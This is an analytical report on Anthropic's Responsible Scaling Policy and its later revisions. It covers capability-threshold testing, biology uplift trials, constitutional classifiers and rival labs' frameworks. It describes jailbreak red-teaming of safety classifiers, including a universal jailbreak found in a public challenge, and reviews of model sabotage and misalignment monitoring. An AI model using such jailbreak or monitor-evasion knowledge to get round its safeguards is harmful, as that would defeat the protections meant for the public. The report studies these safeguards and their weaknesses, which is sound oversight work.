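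| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Study how the company could work under extreme security | 15 May, later moved to 30 September | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype for checking which weights produced an output | 30 September | Achieved, and running on live systems |
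| Report on how keeping more customer data could help detect misuse | 1 April | Finished on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July | Counted as finished on 8 July |
| Find jailbreaks better than paid outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and models against Claude's published principles | 1 October | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |
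| Make a wide range of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Under way, with two areas added |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with outsiders who had competed for rewards, using eight test questions on each of three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching this goal but did so three months early, which suggests that people took it seriously.

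The security study also supports Karnofsky. Under the old policy, protection against governments was a distant requirement that nobody knew how to meet. By October, Anthropic had built a small working version of this protection, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. In May the company doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years, but by October it planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon.

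The retired goal is harder to interpret. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against the principles it publishes for Claude. It reports that the check found nothing its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped checking routinely. Flexible goals are meant to let a company drop useless work. But Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it intended, and it withdrew the whole goal 18 days after the target date. An outsider can't easily tell a sensible revision from a quiet retreat, although the public log at least shows that the goal changed.

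Several of the finished goals also required only writing a document or choosing a project. Some of the work might have happened without the Roadmap. When Anthropic decided not to set another goal on customer data, it said that other internal processes would keep that project moving.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its main security goal isn't due until July of that year. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed that threshold before its security was ready. It has since removed that requirement, so it would now have to report the gap but could continue.

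### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky concedes that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. Anthropic must publish Roadmaps and Risk Reports, but a company could satisfy the same rules with easy goals and thin reports. He never expected a safety framework to change a company where nobody valued safety. For protection, he relies on employees who care about the work and on outsiders, who can compare what companies publish and press the weaker ones to improve.

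Zvi Mowshowitz is less willing to rely on goodwill. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complains that Anthropic has promised to make good arguments but will itself decide which arguments are good. He finds almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

GovAI disliked the update at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Its researchers also doubted that a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk would alarm people as much as a pause would. They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought a pause was likely, and no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, or covered models that only its staff could use. But they warned that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

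The reports so far contain some unwelcome findings. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case that misaligned models won't cause a catastrophe into eight claims and lists reasons it might be wrong. One is that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had failed to notice. These admissions fit Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be franker when frankness doesn't trigger a pause. The gap also shows that a company can unknowingly fall short for months on safeguards it has promised to maintain.

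Anthropic invited outside reviews before its rules required any. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed the automated-research section of the first Risk Report. Both times METR expected the company to revise the public text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR, which by then had extensive access to internal data, thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

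Such a public disagreement is useful because it gives readers an opinion besides the company's, but METR still has no power to stop anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR's willingness to disagree partly answers the doubt about its independence, but not the objection about authority.

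GovAI thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer something else.

Anthropic could also have made a narrower promise, to halt for up to three months to finish a safeguard it already knows how to build, with outsiders judging when it is ready. Karnofsky's objections are much weaker against this than against a halt that might last for years while a company looks for safeguards nobody knows how to build. GovAI suggested smaller steps too, such as guaranteed staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Any of these would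 have made a goal harder to neglect, and none would have committed Anthropic to stop for years.

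## What happened when models reached the thresholds

The case for capability thresholds depends on two predictions: that developers can tell when a model reaches a threshold, and that safeguards will be ready by then or soon afterwards. The first real tests of both came in 2025 and 2026, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind approached thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated research. The companies usually couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold, but they often had safeguards ready anyway, and the delays they announced lasted weeks.

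### Why passing a test shows so little

As Karnofsky's weapons example showed, failing an easy test can rule out danger, but passing it doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. A pass is evidence of danger only while most harmless models fail the test.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model could coach a novice to make a weapon. A model with this ability would pass a biology quiz 99 percent of the time, while at first only 10 percent of harmless models pass. Failing the quiz cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 0.3 percent, and passing raises it to about 71 percent. A few years later, harmless models have improved enough at biology that 90 percent of them pass too. Passing now raises the chance only to about 22 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing from that result.

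Real biology tests had reached this second stage by 2025. Human experts score 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reported a score of 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 40 percent, and the company considered it safe enough for the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, so beating the experts didn't distinguish models that needed stronger safeguards from those that didn't.

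Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this problem the "zone of ambiguity". The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, but its own uncertainty made its case weak.

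### Two days of planning and eight weeks in a laboratory

More realistic tests compare people who have a model with people who don't. Anthropic ran one in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

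The internet group averaged 25 percent. The group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points. That was about 2.5 times the internet group's score, and Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times. Even if the internet group's score were exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, so the trial couldn't show whether the model had reached the threshold. Every participant also made critical mistakes, which makes it hard to say how much a better plan would help.

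Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and in February 2026 it called the results ambiguous. Karnofsky wrote the same day that results from a "well-resourced" randomised trial were forthcoming. Neither named the study. The closest public match is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which was published six days before those statements. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, but it may not be the trial that Anthropic and Karnofsky meant.

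The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but no AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work or told them which materials to choose.

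The tasks imitated the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 69 percent against 55 percent, but chance could plausibly explain that gap. They also got further through the work, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

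The trial is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models used by novices, but a modest one is still possible. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

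It also showed why written tests can mislead. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and beginners couldn't easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

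The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models came out during the trial. When the results appeared, developers were already having to decide about stronger systems that nobody in the trial had used. The co-author proposed running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. That could work for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can tighten the filters if a trial has worrying results, which it can't do for a model whose weights have been downloaded.

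Karnofsky came to think it had been a mistake to expect a single "risk line" that would appear early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to convince governments. Better trials could reduce the uncertainty, but they would have to be much faster to resolve it before a release.

### The same uncertainty about automated research

Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether models could do the company's work. The old threshold was the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher. To rule out that ability, Anthropic used a set of research tasks with a cutoff score of 0.6. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

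Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. None thought it more likely than not that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into such a replacement within three months. They said it struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks and to judge priorities. But they estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. In May, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion and criticised the argument's rigour.

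Outside testers were also running out of hard enough tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In reaching that judgement, METR drew on the general trend, mistakes the model made in open-ended work and information from Anthropic.

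More access to internal data helped less than one might expect. Anthropic gave METR a large amount of it for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's published conclusions.

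### Activating ASL-3 without an answer

Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model counted as having passed a threshold unless Anthropic could show that it was far enough below. The biological threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon.

On 22 May 2025, eight days after that version of the policy took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it was no longer comfortable saying the safeguards were unnecessary. It released Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2, because people using that model in the planning trial had scored only 1.7 times as well as the internet group. Nine months later, Anthropic still wrote only that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold.

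This rule let Anthropic act before the science was settled. It works well when the safeguards are ready and not too burdensome, because a false alarm then only uses some computing power and wrongly blocks some questions. At a threshold whose safeguards don't exist yet, the same rule would stop the company on mere suspicion, possibly for years. The success of ASL-3 shows that a company can handle an uncertain threshold it has prepared for, but not that the approach would work at a threshold that calls for protection against governments.

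Anthropic has not reported any delay to Opus 4 and says it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost. In May 2024, a year before it activated them, about 8 percent of its employees were already working on security or related areas. Supporters expected conditional pauses to work this way, with developers preparing early enough that they never have to pause.

Missing the deadline for the ASL-3 safeguards would not automatically have kept Opus 4 off the market, though. The 2025 policy would have allowed Anthropic to reduce the risk by other means until the safeguards were ready.

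### What the classifiers cost

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the method. Anthropic's researchers wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user asks, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

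Anthropic first tested a prototype by paying outsiders to attack it. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question. None found one, but the prototype also blocked far too many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in automated tests. It also raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

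In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version of its classifiers. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The classifiers made attacks slow and difficult, but one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

Later versions needed much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a lightweight check screens all conversations and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Part of the check reads the model's internal activity, which is already calculated, so it adds little work. The system used one-fortieth of the computing power of a comparable single classifier that examined every full exchange. It refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and held up well against another 1,700 hours of attacks.

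Averages like these don't show that refusals fall mainly on biologists and chemists, since most people never ask about viruses. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in a way that cut biology-related interventions by about 85 percent, which suggests that the earlier settings had often interfered with ordinary science. The company also exempts some customers from the classifiers. By February 2026, one large life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users also had exemptions, as did people with US security clearances on isolated government networks.

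Each exemption gives an attacker another route to the unfiltered model. Anthropic vets exempt users by hand, and since November 2025 it has exempted named individuals at large organisations instead of the whole organisation.

The classifiers worked well after release, but not perfectly. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month have tried to find one. In 2025 it predicted that strong, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of none that had become public. It did learn of some privately, and fixing them took longer than it had hoped.

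### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models hard to jailbreak. He says researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. The policy also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, a reason to take part in decisions across the company that could weaken the protection.

Writing a public report on the safeguards had a similar effect. When staff later proposed changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next report. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged careless changes without forbidding useful ones.

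He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort. He thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, but he has doubts about the heavy focus on protecting the model weights.

The classifiers also had a large gap that nobody at Anthropic noticed for eleven months. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the outside contractors the company pays to chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes this to a setting meant for internal use, which had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

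When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search the old conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice, but said it now thought other undiscovered gaps were more likely. It also raised its February rating of the risk from known weapons, from "very low" to "low".

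The first conditional safeguard was in place on time for customers but almost a year late for contractors. The launch date shows only that Anthropic had built the safeguard, so someone also has to check that it is running everywhere the model is.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached similar points within months, and they were just as unsure whether their models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's revised framework requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, which in biology means the model can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. In June 2025, the company warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach this level.

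A month later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as its first "High" model in biology. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. The safeguards resembled Anthropic's, with a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a slower monitor that checked whether the answers were dangerous.

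OpenAI took the same approach to hacking risks in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company couldn't rule out that the model met its "High" level for cybersecurity, which covers automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It offered the model in its own products immediately but held back access through the programming interface that lets outside developers build it into their own software. It also set up a scheme to give vetted security professionals fuller access.

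Google DeepMind's tests include a warning level below each threshold, to leave time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks in spring 2025. The company thought a later version might reach the threshold within months, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards. That August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added safeguards although it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

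The announced delays were short:

| Model and release date | Delay | Part played by the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | None reported | Required the safeguards, which were ready at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | None reported | Its warning level led to faster work on safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | None reported | Required the safeguards, which were ready at launch |
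| OpenAI's open-weight models, August 2025 | About three weeks | Probably a cause, since the tests checked for "High" ability |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | About ten weeks from announcement to release | Possibly a partial cause, since Google cited extra safety tests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | None in OpenAI's own products, but a later start for outside developers | Probably a partial cause |

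The two clearest delays came from testing rather than from waiting for late safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed two models whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted more safety tests and could not recall the weights once they were out. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it did not reach the "High" threshold. Google announced Deep Think in May and said it needed extra time for safety evaluations and advice from experts. It also used those weeks to collect feedback from early testers, so not all of the wait counts as a safety delay.

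These cases can't be used to rank the three companies, because the companies define their thresholds differently. One company's "High" and another's warning level could describe much the same ability. In addition, in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a trial with human participants for Anthropic but none for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The releases may also have gone smoothly because each company decides for itself when the evidence is strong enough to treat a model as dangerous. If a company tends to make that decision only once its safeguards are nearly ready, it will seem well prepared every time a model crosses a threshold. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know how far along the safeguards were when staff first saw the worrying results.

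### Whether safeguards kept the risk low

A threshold system could appear to be working simply because models can't yet cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk low or very low in all four of its categories, but for different reasons. The ratings for new weapons and automated research relied on the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. The rating for sabotage by the model itself relied on those limits combined with monitoring and tests that found no dangerous goals. Only the rating for known weapons depended mainly on safeguards.

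METR's October review returned to sabotage by the model itself, which Anthropic's August report covers under misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards or to training meant to give models good aims.

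The reviewers also thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of what was needed to confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version of its report made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have guessed. The reviewers worked only from the internal version and described their review as fairly lightweight, so this is an informed opinion rather than an audit.

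If they are right, the low risk so far does little to predict future risk, because a model's inability to do harm protects people only until the company trains a more capable one. A working filter can keep protecting people as a model improves, as long as someone keeps improving the filter. So the misalignment thresholds have not yet been needed for the purpose their supporters designed them for.

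The case for the safeguards is strongest for known weapons, but even there nobody can say how many attacks they prevented. If novices gained little from the models of 2025, few would have succeeded even without the filters. The filters may matter much more for stronger models, and a company that waited for proof would have had to build them in a hurry. The METR author's post on the laboratory trial also argues that companies should build such classifiers before a trial shows they are needed, because they probably take teams of engineers months to develop.

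### No company to compare

Nobody knows what the companies would have done without frameworks. Anthropic has commercial reasons to stop its models from helping terrorists, since a single attack traced to Claude could ruin it. It also employs many people who worry about such attacks. It might have built classifiers anyway, perhaps later or with more weaknesses. Karnofsky, who saw the work from inside, thinks the policy made the difference, but he also helped design the policy.

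Other developers don't provide a good control group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by May 2024, a year before the first of these releases. Companies without one then generally had weaker models, different customers or different laws to follow. If one of them released a model without strong filters, any of those differences could be the reason. OpenAI's use of similar classifiers two months after Anthropic doesn't show whether frameworks led to the filters either, because OpenAI may have been following its own framework, copying a rival or responding to similar advances in its own models.

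Comparing two risks within one company is slightly more informative. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set a firm threshold for biological weapons but promised only to keep assessing the danger from hacking. Its strongest protection, the ASL-3 classifiers, covered biological weapons but not hacking, which suggests that the written threshold influenced what the company built. But Anthropic also considered biological weapons the more urgent danger, which may be why it both set the threshold and built the classifiers.

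In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, although the company's policy still had no threshold for hacking. A developer can evidently hold back a model without having promised to, at least when the danger is easy to demonstrate and the developer's leaders want to act.

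## Whether companies keep promises they can rewrite

Anthropic held back Mythos without having promised to. Its 2023 pause commitment was meant for a harder case, in which the company's leaders wanted to carry on. Anthropic never announced that a model had triggered the commitment, so outsiders never saw whether it would stop the company in that case. But they could see how Anthropic amended its policy, and whether it tended to do so just as the old wording was about to become burdensome.

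### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish the change before putting it into effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting some tests. It described only one situation that might justify loosening its restrictions substantially, in which a global catastrophe was imminent, for example because a rogue state was scaling recklessly, and AI could help to stop it. The company would consult governments before loosening the restrictions and make its case in public as far as possible.

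Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can reject the company's choice of outside reviewers, but the policy gives it no veto over amendments. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give earlier notice, so the board could remove a requirement the day before the company would have breached it.

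Other provisions make it harder for Anthropic to break the policy in secret, but not to weaken it openly. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on the reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the firm could confirm that the board had properly approved an amendment without asking whether the change made a catastrophe more likely.

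### What changed before the promise went

Anthropic revised the policy three times before removing the pause commitment. The main changes, taken from the company's changelog, went in both directions:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them | Looser |
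| October 2024 | Early signs that a model can copy itself and survive lead to more tests, no longer automatically to ASL-3 | Abilities at that level don't need ASL-3 | Looser |
| October 2024 | The company must argue that a model is far enough below a threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | Stricter on proof, looser on method |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Progress might outpace testing | Stricter |
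| March 2025 | No more promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers don't depend on theft | Looser |

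In October 2024 Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. One round of tests finished three days late. The company had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area of risk, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin.

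Anthropic considered the added risk minimal in each case, and outsiders might never have heard of these lapses if the company hadn't reported them. In response, it doubled the testing interval it had missed by three days and dropped the margin it hadn't established. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. Both changes may have been sensible, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one, but a company that relaxes rules after missing them can appear compliant without meeting its original commitments.

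The March 2025 change removed a promise that defenders of the policy had relied on. In 2023, when critics complained that nothing in the policy would stop Anthropic after ASL-3, Evan Hubinger replied that the company had committed to develop conditions for halting by the time it reached that level. Anthropic withdrew the general promise about seven weeks before it released its first ASL-3 model. But in the same revision, it added further thresholds, gave more detail on the safeguards they would require, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

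### The insider footnote

Anthropic narrowed its security requirements days before they took effect. It amended a footnote on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May. Until the amendment, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The amendment excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

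Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It said the danger from known biological weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft. It also said few employees were capable of stealing a model. For automated research, the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

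The argument about biological weapons has a gap. An employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people a model without safeguards, and the company could not patch those copies as it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic might still be right that this is unlikely. But it had published the wider standard seven months earlier, and its explanation doesn't depend on anything it learned in between.

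Karnofsky's view that stopping skilled insiders was not feasible suggests why Anthropic made the change when it did. If he was right, the amendment lowered the requirement to what the company could meet by the launch date. Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision and published a marked-up copy, so it did not hide the change. It could instead have kept the wider standard and admitted to missing it, or delayed the model.

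Most of the changes that loosened the policy concerned tests and safeguards that Anthropic was already using or would soon need, while most of those that tightened it concerned abilities its models had not yet reached. Critics would expect this pattern from a company that adjusts its rules to suit its next release. A more innocent explanation is that a company finds the faults in a rule when it tries to apply it. To tell the two apart, one would want an example of Anthropic finding a rule too weak just before a launch and tightening it even though this caused a delay, but the public changelog contains none.

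After the May revision, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it removed that commitment nine months later.

### Whether removing the promise broke it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company "to a mast". By his account, when he asked about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, they answered that any such promise had been vague, whereas the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Some added that they were aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it.

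*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reprints a public exchange from 2023 in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment in bold type, and accused the critic of not having read it.

Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the policy drew its lines, and that he never claimed they couldn't change. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably. He says he expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, as other projects of his had.

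The policy's text supports part of this defence, since Anthropic said from the start that it would amend the document. But the warning about other developers grew over time. The 2023 version had only the clause about an extreme emergency, and a footnote ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. The second version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

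In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment instead of using that clause. It did so because it thought a situation in which careful developers paused while others raced ahead was likely enough to prepare for, though it acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen". So someone who had read every escape clause in the policy would still not have known that the company might drop the promise before a rival had triggered one.

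The 2023 policy also described its ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". Anthropic may have meant "binding" in the economic sense, where a constraint is binding if it changes what someone does. Many readers would have taken it to mean that the company could not remove the constraints.

Whether this amounts to a broken promise depends on what Anthropic promised. If it promised to follow the policy for as long as the policy was in force, it seems to have done so apart from a few small lapses. If it promised to pause when its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it withdrew that promise before it had to pause. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when the person making it keeps an unrestricted right to withdraw, and courts won't enforce such a promise. Critics say that if the policy was a promise of this kind, employees should have described it that way. But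 the word "commit" appeared throughout the document, and people outside the company took it literally.

Some of those people say they acted on it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the impression Anthropic gave helped the company by making work there more acceptable to people who worried about AI. The essay describes this as a repeat of the earlier episode over the capability frontier, when Anthropic benefited from a widespread belief that it did little to correct. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls that employees cited the frontier promise in 2022 as a reason for him to worry less, and later cited the RSP. One defender replied that few people have said exactly who promised them what and which plans they made as a result. Nobody has collected such accounts systematically, so the number of people who relied on the promise is unknown.

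The two sides disagree less about whether Anthropic should have dropped the commitment. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should never have published it and should answer for breaking it. Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly rewriting the policy on the day it wanted to release a model. GovAI, which also preferred an open withdrawal, fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

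Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the company but conceded that it had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026. He said it was now trying to work out which firm commitments would do the most good. Habryka replied that nobody can work this out by making firm commitments, because a commitment that the company is still experimenting with isn't firm.

Anthropic lost some goodwill by breaking, or withdrawing, the promise. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from the company's main safety promises, and by April a prediction market on whether its commitments would ever force a pause stood at about zero. But nine months later the company completed the largest initial public offering on record, so the damage was evidently bearable. In the longer term, outsiders may give less weight to its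 next promise, which would hurt most if Anthropic ever needed rivals or governments to believe one.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The framework requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" ability, and also during the development of a model with "Critical" ability. OpenAI says it will halt development at the Critical level until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough. Reviewers criticised this commitment because writing down a standard is much easier than meeting it. An internal safety group advises on these decisions, and the company's leaders make them. The rewrite also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, has narrowed its promises.

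Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are low enough. Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company will make it generally available only after one of its own governance bodies accepts the safety case. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also applies this kind of review to large-scale internal use. METR also counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, but the framework's clearest conditions are about release.

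Both companies can change their frameworks without outside consent. Each promises to halt in some circumstances, but the people who would have to order the halt can also redefine those circumstances. Anthropic's experience is therefore relevant to them, even though, unlike Anthropic, they have not removed their halting provisions.

### How far companies have kept other voluntary promises

Companies have rarely had to act on a promise to pause, so researchers have studied other promises that companies have had to act on. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the public disclosures of all sixteen companies that had signed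 against a detailed rubric based on these commitments.

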